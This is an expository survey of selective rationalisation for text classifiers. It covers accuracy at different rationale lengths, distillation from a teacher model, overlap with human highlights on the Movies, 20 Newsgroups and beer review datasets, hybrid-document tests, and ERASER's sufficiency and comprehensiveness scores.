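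Because a model's layers mix information between words, a mask applied to the vectors from a late layer may not fully hide the words it drops. The vector for "dull" may already contain traces of "fine", so the predictor would receive information about a word that the rationale leaves out. Dai and Goebel therefore apply the mask to the initial word vectors, before any mixing. They add word positions after masking, so the predictor can still tell where the selected words stood in the review. Paranjape and colleagues instead block the dropped sentences in every layer of the predictor.

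Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, departed further from the original design by using a single transformer that reads the full text once and produces both a label and, for each possible label, a mask with values between 0 and 1. The classifier trains on complete texts as usual. To train the masks, the method makes two altered copies of each text. One copy fades out the words with low mask values by blending their vectors with an uninformative one, and the other does the same to the words with high values. The same model then classifies both copies, and the loss falls when it predicts the correct label from the first but not from the second. This step adjusts only the masks and doesn't train the classifier to do better on the altered copies.

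Blending is smooth, so the method needs no random draws or substitute gradients. Interlocking can't occur because the classifier's training never depends on the masks. The method gets unbroken phrases by letting each word's score also raise or lower the mask values of its neighbours, by an amount that declines with distance. Brinner and Zarrieß report that it agrees more closely with human highlights than earlier methods do on two datasets, including "Movies", and they expect no loss of accuracy because the classifier can use the whole text.

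That last advantage requires giving up the guarantee that defines selective rationalisation, which is that the label depends only on the selected words. Here the label comes from all 13 words of the sample review, so "fine" can still influence it when the mask highlights "dull" and "far too long". Brinner and Zarrieß argue that these rationales explain the classification, whereas those of other models dictate it. The method doesn't ensure that the explanations are accurate, so their accuracy has to be measured, as with LIME.

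## What accuracy is lost when fewer words are kept

Selective models, whose predictor receives only part of a text, usually make more mistakes than classifiers that read all of it. *UNIREX* (2021) gives two causes: the selector hides most of the input from the predictor, and the two components are hard to train together. The first is inherent in the design, but the second depends on the training method and seems to account for most of the accuracy losses reported on IMDB.

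### Accuracy and rationale ratio

To measure the loss in accuracy, researchers train models at several rationale ratios and plot test accuracy against the ratio. Let A(r) be the test accuracy of a model that keeps, on average, a share r of the words. A(1) is the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, and A(1) − A(r) is the loss. Each point usually comes from a separate model, trained with its own length penalty or target.

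Suppose a model reaches 89% accuracy at a ratio of 10%. Its selector reads the whole text and keeps a tenth of the words, and its trained predictor gets the label right 89% of the time from those words alone. The other nine tenths may still contain plenty of evidence, because a different tenth might have worked equally well. A person who skimmed a random tenth of the review might do much worse, since they would not have read the rest before choosing. The 89% is also only a lower bound on the accuracy possible at that ratio, because a better-trained model might do better with the same number of words.

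An experiment on images by Dai and Goebel shows how far below the limit a model can fall. They used vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches (here 196), so the selector picks patches instead of words. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs for three model sizes. The actual ratios were within one percentage point of those listed.

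| Patches kept | Base (largest) | Small | Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.915 | 0.703 | 0.634 |
| 15% | 0.964 | 0.889 | 0.797 |
| 25% | 0.961 | 0.933 | 0.879 |
| 45% | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.935 |
| 75% | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.960 |
| 100% | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.968 |

The three models' accuracies are within two points of each other on whole images but 28 points apart when only 5% of the patches are kept. The largest model still reaches 0.915 with about 5% of the patches, so missing evidence can't explain why the smallest one stops at 0.634. The smallest model either picks worse patches or makes worse use of them.

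### Both datasets in one study

In 2022, Dai and colleagues trained selective models on IMDB and 20 Newsgroups with standard joint training. They needed pairs of models for a scheme in which two models exchange rationales, but they also report how each model performed alone.

The selector and the predictor are both convolutional networks, which slide filters along the text. These filters cover three, four or five neighbouring words at a time. Each word is represented by a GloVe vector, a list of 300 numbers learned beforehand from which words occur together. Dai and colleagues cut posts to 80 words and reviews to 200, and trained two nearly identical models at each of two penalty settings. Where the two averages differ, the table gives both.

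| Dataset | λ₁ (words) | λ₂ (switches) | Words selected | Mask switches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.005 | 0 | 11.3, 11.2 | 17.1, 16.8 | 0.55, 0.54 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.001 | 0.001 | 21.8, 22.7 | 21.9, 21.5 | 0.58, 0.57 |
| IMDB | 0.001 | 0 | 14.0, 17.6 | 21.8, 26.5 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 29.2, 27.4 | 37.1, 35.5 | 0.82 |

The two settings keep about 14% and 28% of a post of the full 80 words. In a 200-word review, they keep 7 to 9% and about 14%. Roughly doubling the number of words kept raised accuracy by three points on 20 Newsgroups and one point on IMDB.

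The switch counts show that these rationales are fragmented. A span in the middle of a text produces two switches, one at each end, so 17 switches correspond to about 8.5 spans. With 11.3 words selected, the average span is 1.3 words long. The average is also 1.3 words on IMDB at the stricter setting. At the looser setting it rises to about 1.6 words on IMDB and 2 on 20 Newsgroups, so even there the selector mostly picks single words and pairs.

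Without a penalty on switches, the newsgroups selections are barely more connected than words chosen at random. Eleven words scattered at random over an 80-word post would produce about 19 switches, compared with the 17 observed. At the looser setting, which does penalise switches, the models average 22, compared with about 32 for random scattering.

Dai and colleagues do not report A(1), the accuracy of the same networks on the full texts, so we can't calculate the loss. The penalties also change between the settings, with λ₁ falling to a fifth of its value and λ₂ rising from zero. Some of the added words may only fill gaps, so the gain from length alone could be larger than three points and one point.

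The averages also leave out some failed runs. Dai and colleagues trained six pairs of models at each setting and discarded a pair if its two models differed by more than three points on the development data. This removed four of the 24 pairs, two of them at the stricter newsgroups setting. They mention that one IMDB model can reach 80% while its partner gets only 60%.

A full-text accuracy from another study can't replace the missing one for 20 Newsgroups, because the published figures vary too much. *When Stability meets Sufficiency* (2021) is about explaining finished classifiers, and a three-layer network with 64% accuracy was good enough for that purpose. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ* (2011) lists accuracies between 86% and 94% for several older methods. Those methods were tested on random splits, which can put posts from the same discussion in both the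 training and the test set, whereas the usual split is by date. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) notes that several versions of the dataset are also in circulation. Compared with these accuracies, a selective model with 55% accuracy would have lost between 9 and 39 points.

No later study appears to report the accuracy of a selective model on the 20-way task. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier trained such models on this task, but their table of accuracy losses omits 20 Newsgroups. The figures of 0.54 to 0.58 come from small networks without a pretrained transformer, so current models would probably do better.

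### How few words an IMDB review needs

The evidence on IMDB is much better. Guerreiro and Martins report that a recurrent network given the full reviews reaches an F1 score of 0.90, and that SPECTRA averages the same score over five runs when limited to 20% of the words. They also trained SPECTRA once at each of several budgets, on IMDB and on two other datasets with shorter texts, which gives a curve of score against budget for each dataset.

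| Budget | IMDB reviews | AG News (four topics) | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.891 | 0.870 | 0.578 |
| 5% | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.726 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.915 | 0.799 |
| 15% | 0.893 | 0.916 | 0.798 |
| 20% | 0.891 | 0.918 | 0.803 |
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

On IMDB, keeping four words from a 200-word review gives about the same accuracy as keeping forty, and the small differences between rows mean little because each row comes from a single run. SPECTRA's budget is close to a true word count at test time because Guerreiro and Martins divide the scores by 0.001, which pushes nearly every mask value to 0 or 1. Fractional mask values, which SPECTRA allows, would let extra words in.

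The Treebank also has positive and negative labels, but its texts are single sentences, and 2% of a 20-word sentence is less than half a word. The score falls to 0.578 because almost nothing is left to read. The same ratio is therefore stricter on short texts than on long ones, because it keeps fewer words.

Guerreiro and Martins also retrained earlier methods on IMDB using the same kind of recurrent network. The model of Lei and colleagues, trained with REINFORCE, scored 0.84 when it kept the highest-scoring 20% of words and 0.65 when it had to keep one unbroken span of that length. The Gumbel-Softmax version scored 0.74 and 0.72 under the same two rules. SPECTRA scored 0.90 with a fifth of the words, so these shortfalls come from the training method and the selection rule. The test may also have put the older methods at a disadvantage. They tended to select all the words or none, so Guerreiro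 and Martins imposed the 20% limit afterwards, and the predictors probably received selections unlike those they had trained on.

Two other methods kept far fewer than 20% of the words. A model with sparse attention, which gives most words a weight of exactly zero, scored 0.89 with about 2% of the words. HardKuma kept about 3%, but its reported mean score of 0.87 is below its reported range of 0.90 to 0.91. Its AG News mean is above the range given there, so the two means have probably been swapped, which would make the IMDB score 0.90.

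Jacovi and Goldberg collected accuracy losses from a wider set of studies and expressed them as relative increases in error. If a full-text classifier gets 10% of reviews wrong and a selective model gets 12% wrong, the error increases by 20%, although accuracy falls by only two percentage points. The table gives these increases for four of their nine datasets.

| Method | IMDB | AG News | Treebank (two classes) | "Movies" |
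|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 22 | 33 | 23 | 160 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 13 | 199 | 3 | no result |
| FRESH | 15 | 50 | 90 | 20 |

If full-text accuracy on IMDB were 0.90, the three increases in error would lower it to about 0.88 to 0.89. A low starting error can also make the percentage increase large. If the full-text error on AG News were 7%, an increase of 199% would raise it to about 21%. Jacovi and Goldberg took figures from earlier papers where they could, and the underlying networks differ, so they warn against using the table to rank the methods. They question whether any loss is necessary, since people can highlight the reasons for a decision without becoming less accurate.

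### Learning what to select from a larger model

Dai and Goebel (2026) report the most recent of these IMDB results. Their method, REKD (Rationale Extraction with Knowledge Distillation), uses knowledge distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In REKD, both networks are selective models, and the student imitates the teacher's selections as well as its predictions.

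The teacher first trains in the usual way. The student then minimises

0.3 · (its own loss) + 0.7 · (0.5 · selection mismatch + τ² · prediction mismatch)

The student's own loss is the usual prediction loss plus a length penalty. The selection mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed for each word, between the teacher's and student's smoothed Gumbel-Softmax values for keeping and dropping that word. The prediction mismatch is the same divergence between their label probabilities. Dividing scores by a high temperature τ makes this term's gradients very small, and multiplying the term by τ² compensates.

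Suppose the teacher's smoothed value for keeping "dull" is 0.9. The mismatch for that word is 0.37 if the student's value is 0.5, and 0.04 if it is 0.8. Each word has its own target, whereas in ordinary training the whole selection shares one prediction loss.

The targets also become stricter during training because the teacher and student share a temperature that falls from 5 to 0.1. If the teacher's noisy score for keeping a word is 2 higher than its score for dropping it, the target is 0.60 at the start and almost exactly 1 at the end. Early on, the student learns only which words the teacher tends to keep, but later it has to match the teacher's actual choices.

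On IMDB, Dai and Goebel cut each review to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and aimed to keep 10% of them, or about 26. The teacher was a selective model built from BERT Base, and the students used the smaller BERT Small and BERT Mini. Each accuracy is an average over ten runs.

| Model | Full text | About 10% of tokens, no teacher | About 10% of tokens, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.914 | 0.912 | (is the teacher) |
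| BERT Small | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
| BERT Mini | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.892 |

Without a teacher, the losses are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 points. These are relative increases in error of about 2%, 7% and 11%, all below the figures that Jacovi and Goldberg collected. The smaller models lose more here too, although all three use the same reviews and nearly the same limit.

With a teacher, students given a tenth of the text outperform the same kind of network given all of it, by 1.7 points for Small and 1.5 for Mini. Results varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The full text contains everything in the rationale, so the students can't have had more evidence. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher passes on strong predictive patterns that the full-text networks did not learn. In one of their examples, BERT Mini without a teacher was misled by a review's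 criticism of a television adaptation of the film. With a teacher, it followed the teacher's rationale and labelled the review correctly.

Other differences between the models could have produced the gain. A selective BERT Small contains two BERT Small networks, one to select words and one to predict the label, while the full-text classifier has only one and was trained without a teacher. A fairer comparison would train BERT Small on full reviews with BERT Base as its teacher, but Dai and Goebel do not report one. The student may also learn the teacher's prediction and convey it through the words it selects, a problem known as encoding.

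Dai and Goebel tested the parts of their method separately only on CIFAR-10. With 15% of the patches kept, the Small vision model had an accuracy of 0.889 without a teacher and 0.968 with one. Imitating only the teacher's selections gave 0.967, while imitating only its label probabilities gave 0.702, which is worse than having no teacher. The model reached 0.911 when it learned from another model of its own size, so stable targets help a little, but most of the gain comes from the larger model's selections. The image models trained with a teacher still did worse than the full-image classifiers, so the method has so far beaten the full input only on IMDB.

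### Why topics may need more words

Accuracies of 0.81 on IMDB and 0.55 on 20 Newsgroups are closer than they look, because guessing would score 0.50 on IMDB but about 0.05 on 20 Newsgroups. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, they become 0.62 and 0.53. The experiments of Dai and colleagues lack full-text scores, so they can't show that newsgroup posts lose more accuracy when words are cut, but there are good reasons to expect it.

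A rationale has to supply more information for 20 Newsgroups than for IMDB. Sentiment takes one yes-or-no answer, while a choice between 20 equally likely groups takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3. A film review also tends to repeat its verdict, so a selector that misses "dull" may still find "too long". In a newsgroup post, a word can narrow the choice without settling it. *Bayesian group latent factor analysis with structured sparsity* (2014) lists "god", "bible" and "christian" as the top words shared by the groups on atheism, Christianity and miscellaneous religion. A rationale made of these words would narrow the 20 groups to three.

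Other words are more specific, such as "hockey" and "nhl", which help to separate the two sports groups in *Supervised Multivariate Learning with Simultaneous Feature Auto-grouping and Dimension Reduction* (2021). Words this specific are useful for only one or two groups. In the same study, a linear model limited to the same 16 words for every post was right only 31.3% of the time. Those words came from a random vocabulary of 200, which was a severe handicap, but any list of 16 is too short to include a separate word for each of the 20 groups. A selector can pick different words in each post, but it has to learn which words matter for all 20 groups.

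The 20 Newsgroups benchmark also has fewer training examples. Dai and colleagues trained on 10,000 reviews for each sentiment but only about 450 posts for each newsgroup. Part of the lower accuracy may therefore be due to the smaller training set rather than the word limit.

Some posts are hard to classify even with every word available. *When Stability meets Sufficiency* includes an example from the medicine group that asks about a medical instrument but also tells an old story about a Civil War soldier, a bullet and a young woman "of unimpeachible virtue", whom the soldier then marries. The classifier read the full post and assigned it to the Christianity group. A selector that kept only "medical instrument" could make the post easier to classify, but it would have to identify the story as irrelevant.

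Experiments on other data also suggest that tasks with more classes lose more accuracy, though none isolates the number of classes. On AG News, which has four topics, SPECTRA loses about six points at a budget of 2%, compared with one point on IMDB. But news items are much shorter than film reviews, so 2% leaves fewer words. Dai and Goebel also tested their image models on CIFAR 100, with its 100 classes merged into 20. When only 15% of the patches were kept, the largest model lost 11.7 points, compared with 2.0 on the ten classes of CIFAR 10. They conclude that a low ratio may be too restrictive for finer distinctions. But the 20-class task is also harder with whole images, and image patches are not words, so this is only indirect evidence about 20 Newsgroups.

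### Accuracy under a word limit as a measure of quality

Dai and Goebel argue that the best measure of a rationale is how accurately a model predicts under a fixed limit on the rationale's length. They reject overlap with human highlights as an objective standard because a model learns the patterns in its training data, which may not match what people know. In their example, a model diagnoses cancer from a radiology report because of the hospital's name. An expert would mark the symptoms instead, so the rationale would score badly on overlap, even though it shows the user what the model learned and why the diagnosis may be unreliable. Measuring accuracy also requires no costly human annotation and allows for useful patterns that people have not noticed.

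This argument needs the limit, because a model could otherwise get a high score by selecting everything. The result therefore depends on the limit chosen. On CIFAR 10, the Base and Small models are level when 45% of the patches are kept and 21 points apart when 5% are kept. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, point out that researchers usually choose the length of a rationale ad hoc, and propose setting it separately for each text.

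The measure doesn't detect shortcuts such as the hospital's name in the hospital example. A model that selects the name scores high if the test reports come from the same hospitals as the training reports, so someone has to read the rationale to notice the problem. The same is true of a model that selects "Posting" in raw newsgroup posts. Tests on data from another source can expose such shortcuts. In *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024), a plain rationale model that relied on shortcuts in its training data became less accurate when tested on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

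Accuracy also stayed high when Yu and colleagues planted punctuation clues that led the selector to the wrong sentences. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that the selector and predictor can develop hidden ways of communicating, and that studies with human users would be valuable. They expect distillation to restrict this communication because the student has to follow the teacher's selections. But this helps only if the teacher's selections are sound, which can't be determined from its accuracy.

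Randomly chosen words might be enough to classify film reviews fairly accurately, so a model's score is more informative when compared with that of a predictor trained on random selections of the same length. Even with that comparison, IMDB leaves little room to distinguish good selectors, because BERT Base's loss of 0.2 points is far smaller than the share of wrong or doubtful labels in the test set.

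## Comparing rationales with evidence known in advance

Accuracy under a word limit can't show whether a model selected the right words, so researchers also compare rationales with evidence they know in advance. Most use passages people highlighted. Others build their own test texts so that they know where the evidence is.

### Three scores for overlap

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets with human highlights, including the "Movies" reviews, and proposed common scores for them. Earlier studies had used different datasets and scores, which made their methods hard to compare.

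Token F1 compares the model's selection with the human one word by word. Precision is the share of the model's selected words that people marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the model selected. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a person marks "plot is dull" and "far too long" in the sample review, and the model selects "dull" and "far too long". All four selected words are among the six marked ones, so precision is 1, recall is 4/6 and token F1 is 0.80.

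Span F1 compares unbroken passages, or spans. The intersection over union (IOU) of two spans is the number of words in both, divided by the number in at least one. ERASER counts a selected span as a match if its IOU with any marked span is above 0.5. "Far too long" has an IOU of 1. "Dull" covers one of the three words in "plot is dull", so its IOU is 0.33 and it doesn't match. One of the two spans on each side matches, so precision, recall and span F1 are all 0.50.

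The two scores can move in opposite directions when the selection changes slightly.

| Selected words | Token F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" and "far too long" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "far too long" | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "dull and far too long" | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| "plot is dull and far too long" | 0.92 | 0 |
| all 13 words | 0.63 | 0 |

Dropping "dull" raises span F1, even though the person marked that word. The seven-word selection contains every word the person marked and adds only "and", which joins the two marked passages into a single span. That span has an IOU of 3/7 with each passage, so it matches neither.

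For methods that give each word a score instead of a yes or no, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve. They gradually lower the score needed for a word to be selected and record precision and recall at each step. Suppose a model ranks the words "dull", "long", "fine", "too", "far", "plot", "cast" and then the "is" that precedes "dull" in the text. Precision at the six marked words is 1, 1, 0.75, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.75, and the average, a standard estimate of the area, is 0.86. "Fine" and "cast", which the person did not mark, lower the average because they rank above marked words. In a long text, a random order scores about the share of words that people marked, so the same area is further above chance when they marked fewer words.

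### Two sets of highlights for the same reviews

The highlights in the 2,000 "Movies" reviews come from two rounds of annotation. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators marked evidence for each label, but not necessarily all of it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected fuller highlights for the last two portions of the corpus, which include ERASER's 200 test reviews. The 1,600 training reviews still have the original highlights. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) report in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* that the original highlights cover 7.2% of the words on average and the fuller ones 31.4%.

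This difference alone can greatly change a score. The next table gives token F1 for a review with exactly these shares, assuming the fuller highlights contain all the original ones.

| Selection | Against the original highlights | Against the fuller highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of the words | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Best possible 20% | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Every word | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Exactly the original highlights | 1 | 0.37 |

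The score of a random selection more than doubles when the fuller highlights replace the original ones. A model that had learned to reproduce the training highlights perfectly would score only 0.37 on the test reviews, lower than a model that selected every word. Token F1 on "Movies" therefore means little unless the study also reports which highlights it used and how many words the model selected.

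People don't agree completely either. DeYoung and colleagues had two annotators mark each of 96 reviews and compared each annotator with the majority vote, word by word. The average F1 was 0.80, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.99. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.71. With two annotators, a majority presumably means that both marked the word, which would explain the high recall, since each annotator marked every word that both did. If the two marked similar numbers of words, comparing them directly would give an F1 of about 0.69, so a model that reached 0.69 would agree with a person about as well as another person does.

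### What models score on "Movies"

DeYoung and colleagues tested a BERT-based version of Lei and colleagues' model, trained with and without human highlights. Trained on labels alone, it had a token F1 of 0.322 and a span F1 of 0.012, so it selected some of the highlighted words but almost none of the highlighted passages. Training the selector on the highlights as well raised span F1 to 0.124 but lowered token F1 to 0.285. The selector may have learned to select too little because the training highlights were sparser than the test highlights. Classification F1 hardly changed, going from 0.920 to 0.914.

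Brinner and Zarrieß's input-mask optimisation explains a trained classifier. For each review, it searches for a mask that keeps the classifier confident when the highlighted words remain and makes it less confident when they are removed. Two further terms keep the mask sparse and smooth. The search needs hundreds of passes through the network and takes two to three minutes per review with BERT.

The method scored highest in Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison of ways to explain the same classifier, with a token F1 of 0.473 and a span F1 of 0.163. LIME scored 0.436 and 0.076. But selecting every word would give a token F1 close to 0.48, so the token scores are weak evidence that either method finds the words people mark. The span scores are better evidence, because selecting every word would usually give a span F1 of zero.

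Brinner and Zarrieß avoid this problem in their later paper on self-training, in which a single model both labels the text and learns masks for it. They have every method select as many words in each review as humans highlighted. The last two columns below show scores computed this way.

| Method | Area under the curve | Token F1 | Span score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.316 | 0.312 | 0.002 |
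| LIME | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.014 |
| Input-mask optimisation | 0.428 | 0.423 | 0.118 |
| A2R | 0.474 | 0.486 | 0.046 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 0.516 | 0.508 | 0.066 |
| Self-training | 0.567 | 0.544 | 0.195 |
| Trained on human highlights | 0.670 | 0.626 | 0.169 |

Lei and colleagues' design matches human highlights on individual words better than LIME or input-mask optimisation does, but its low span score suggests that its selections are still scattered. Self-training scores higher on both words and spans, but its classifier uses the whole review. Self-training also scores higher on spans than the model trained on human highlights. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to the mismatch between the sparse training highlights and the fuller test ones.

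Brinner and Zarrieß also trained a network to imitate the masks from input-mask optimisation. Its masks had a token F1 of 0.534, compared with 0.423 for the masks it learned from. They think optimising a mask for one text picks up oddities of that text, which mostly cancel out when a network learns from many texts.

The span score in this table averages the best IoU for each span, without ERASER's threshold. It gives 0.67 for the sample review, where ERASER's span F1 is 0.50, yet papers call both "IoU F1". Token F1 also varies. Input-mask optimisation scores 0.473 in the earlier paper, and in the later one 0.423 at the human length and 0.404 averaged over 19 lengths. Scores on "Movies" are therefore comparable only within a paper, or between papers that calculate them the same way.

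### Newsgroup highlights and the move to beer and hotel reviews

Highlights for 20 Newsgroups are much scarcer. Mohseni and Ragan asked four volunteers, two electrical engineers and two physicians, to mark the words a reader would need to recognise the topic of a post. The annotators saw no model's explanation beforehand, so the highlights don't favour any particular method and other researchers can reuse them.

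The instruction is hard to follow in a post that repeats its topic. If an electronics post mentions both "voltage" and "circuit", removing either word leaves the topic obvious, so one annotator might mark both and another neither. The sample also covers only 100 posts from each of two groups, electronics and medicine, which are easy to tell apart, so it can't show whether a selector finds the few words that separate posts about IBM hardware from posts about Mac hardware.

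The standard IMDB reviews have no human highlights, which is probably a large part of why later work on rationales turned to beer and hotel reviews. The available highlights limit which datasets a study can use. Brinner and Zarrieß, for example, tested input-mask optimisation on "Movies" because they knew of no other suitable dataset with highlighted passages.

Beer and hotel reviews also suit this comparison better than film reviews because the evidence for a label is often in one part of the review. The task is to predict the rating for one aspect, such as a beer's aroma or a hotel's location. If the aspect is aroma, a selector that picks a sentence about the beer's appearance has made a clear mistake. In a film review, almost any words of praise or blame can support the overall label.

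Using beer-aroma reviews, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, gave a trained predictor rationales with varying shares of human-marked words. Once most of the marked words were present, adding the rest hardly improved its predictions, so accuracy alone would barely reveal that some were missing. In their example, a writer comments that the food is delicious and that they like it very much. Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so training for accuracy does little to make the selector pick both. They propose selecting words that produce a large internal response in the network, because input that a network has not learned to use tends to produce a small one.

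Researchers have good measurements of accuracy on IMDB at different rationale lengths. But they moved to other datasets to compare rationales with human judgement, and they can't make that comparison on IMDB's standard test set until someone collects highlights for it. Good overlap on beer reviews doesn't show that rationales on IMDB would match human highlights as well, because the evidence in beer reviews is easier to locate.

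### Hybrid documents

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tested explanations on 20 Newsgroups without human highlights. They split the test posts into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. A classifier trained on ordinary posts then assigned each hybrid to one of the 20 groups. If it chose Middle East politics, for example, the evidence should lie in the sentences from that group.

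Poerner and colleagues then applied each explanation method and took its highest-scoring word. They counted a hit if the word came from a post with the predicted label. In one hybrid that the classifier assigned to Middle East politics, a gradient-based method scored "denominational" highest, which was a miss because the word came from a different group. They discarded 14 to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids because the classifier predicted a group that none of the sentences came from.

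They ran the test on five networks and repeated it on 188 of Mohseni and Ragan's posts, where a hit meant that the annotators had marked the top word. The results below are the lowest and highest hit rates across the networks.

| Method | Hybrid newsgroup documents | Human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.83–0.89 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.79–0.89 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Cell decomposition (four networks) | 0.75–0.80 | 0.36–0.72 |
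| Gradient size | 0.25–0.79 | 0.07–0.74 |
| Random word | 0.19–0.22 | 0.06–0.09 |

LIMSSE is a version of LIME that tests short unbroken pieces of the text instead of deleting random words. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network to divide the output among the words. Both methods did well on the hybrids and the human highlights. Cell decomposition, which splits the output into contributions from each step of a recurrent network, did well on hybrids but much worse on the human highlights. Poerner and colleagues think that on some networks it credits a word's neighbours by mistake. Hybrids don't reveal this error because the neighbours are usually in the same sentence, and any word in the right sentence counts as a hit.

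A sentence also doesn't always match the label of the document it came from. A sentence from an electronics post may have nothing to do with electronics, and a positive review can contain criticism. Poerner and colleagues therefore warn against taking the absolute hit rates too literally, but think comparisons between methods remain valid.

Hybrids work better with many classes than with two. Poerner and colleagues also built them from Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. Choosing a word at random scored 0.66 to 0.70 on these hybrids, because most sentences in a hybrid carried the predicted label. IMDB hybrids would have the same weakness, since IMDB also has two classes.

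Poerner and colleagues left selective models out because such models are too specific in design to suit every task. One could test a selector on the same texts by measuring what share of the words it selects comes from the right sentences. But a selector trained on complete posts might behave differently on ten unrelated sentences, so a poor result would be hard to interpret.

### Should rationales resemble human highlights?

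Poerner and colleagues' data also contain a case where human highlights are misleading. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in 20 Newsgroups, 11 of them in electronics posts. One of the explanation methods marked it as evidence for electronics, but the human annotator did not. The method was probably right about the classifier, since the name appears mostly in electronics posts. The example post still has its "From" line, so the classifier could use the surname as a shortcut, just as Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier could use "Posting".

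Jacovi and Goldberg, like Dai and Goebel, object to judging rationales by how closely they resemble human highlights.

1. A rationale should show which words the model used.
2. A model uses whatever predicts the label in its training data, including biases that people would reject.
3. A faithful rationale from a biased model therefore contains words that people would not mark.
4. Overlap counts those words as errors.

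A faithful rationale can therefore score lower than one that hides the bias. Dai and Goebel still accept that overlap can be somewhat useful, because human knowledge partly coincides with what the data contain.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against making plausibility a goal. Users want an explanation to show how the model decided, but training for plausibility rewards explanations that persuade. They give the invented review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", which a model wrongly labels negative. Suppose the model associates "Iran" with negative reviews more strongly than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would then change the prediction. A selector trained to imitate human highlights would still select "disappointed", because people avoid giving a country's name as a reason.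 Its selection would match the human highlights perfectly, and the user would think the model had innocently misread the review when the prediction came from a prejudice about Iran. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

Much of the disagreement about rationales depends on whether they are meant to show which words the model used or to explain the data. Liu and colleagues describe the purpose of selective rationalisation as explaining the connection between a text and its correct label, rather than the output of a particular model. On that view, human highlights are a sensible reference, and a selector that picks "Kolstad" has failed to find what puts a post in the electronics category.

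Overlap is also useful for explaining the model, as long as researchers don't treat it as a measure of faithfulness. It gives some indication of whether a user can make sense of a rationale. Someone who receives a few commas and prepositions can't dispute the decision or learn from it, even if the predictor did use them. One of the uses Jacovi and Goldberg list is deciding how far to trust a model, which requires the user to compare the selection with what they would expect to see.

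Overlap also tests whether the model relies on evidence that people accept. If a selective model mostly picks words that no expert would mark, a hospital or a court has reason to reject it, however faithful its rationales are. In Dai and Goebel's example of a diagnosis based on the hospital's name, the low score would be a useful warning about the model, not a sign of a faulty explanation. Someone has to read the rationales to find out whether a low score reflects a problem with the model or with the explanation.

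Overlap can be used this way only if the selector was not trained to increase it. If researchers reward a selector for matching human highlights, a high score may show only that the training worked. The objection is therefore stronger against using plausibility as a training goal than against using overlap as one measure among several.

DeYoung and colleagues distinguish agreement with people from faithfulness, and they don't rank models by a single score. But they treat selective models as faithful by construction and report only their agreement with human highlights. A selector that used "Iran" to determine the label and then selected "disappointed" would count as faithful and also get a perfect overlap score.

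## Testing rationales by deleting text

Deletion tests assess faithfulness more directly than overlap with human highlights does. Researchers remove words from a text, run the classifier again and measure how much its prediction changes. ERASER includes two such scores, which have become standard.

### The two scores

Both scores use the label that the classifier predicts for the full text, and follow the probability of that label as words disappear.

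sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | rationale only)

comprehensiveness = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the rationale)

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the whole sample review, 0.90 for the rationale alone ("dull" and "far too long"), and 0.60 for the nine remaining words ("The cast is fine but the plot is and"). Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. A good rationale has low sufficiency, because it supports the prediction almost as well as the full text does, and high comprehensiveness, because the classifier is much less certain without it.

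Selecting all 13 words would do well on both scores, so these scores, like accuracy, mean little unless the reader knows how long the rationale is. For methods that rank words, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They ranked the words of the "Movies" reviews in four ways, all for the same BERT-based classifier.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
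|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both scores, but it agreed with human highlights little better than the random ranking did. Attention agreed with them best.

### Scoring a selective model

The classifier in that comparison takes the whole review as input, but the predictor in a selective model takes only the rationale, so p(label | full text) has no obvious value. If it means the model's own output for the review, it equals p(label | rationale), and sufficiency is 0 for every text, however poor the rationale. With that reading, comprehensiveness in the example would be 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

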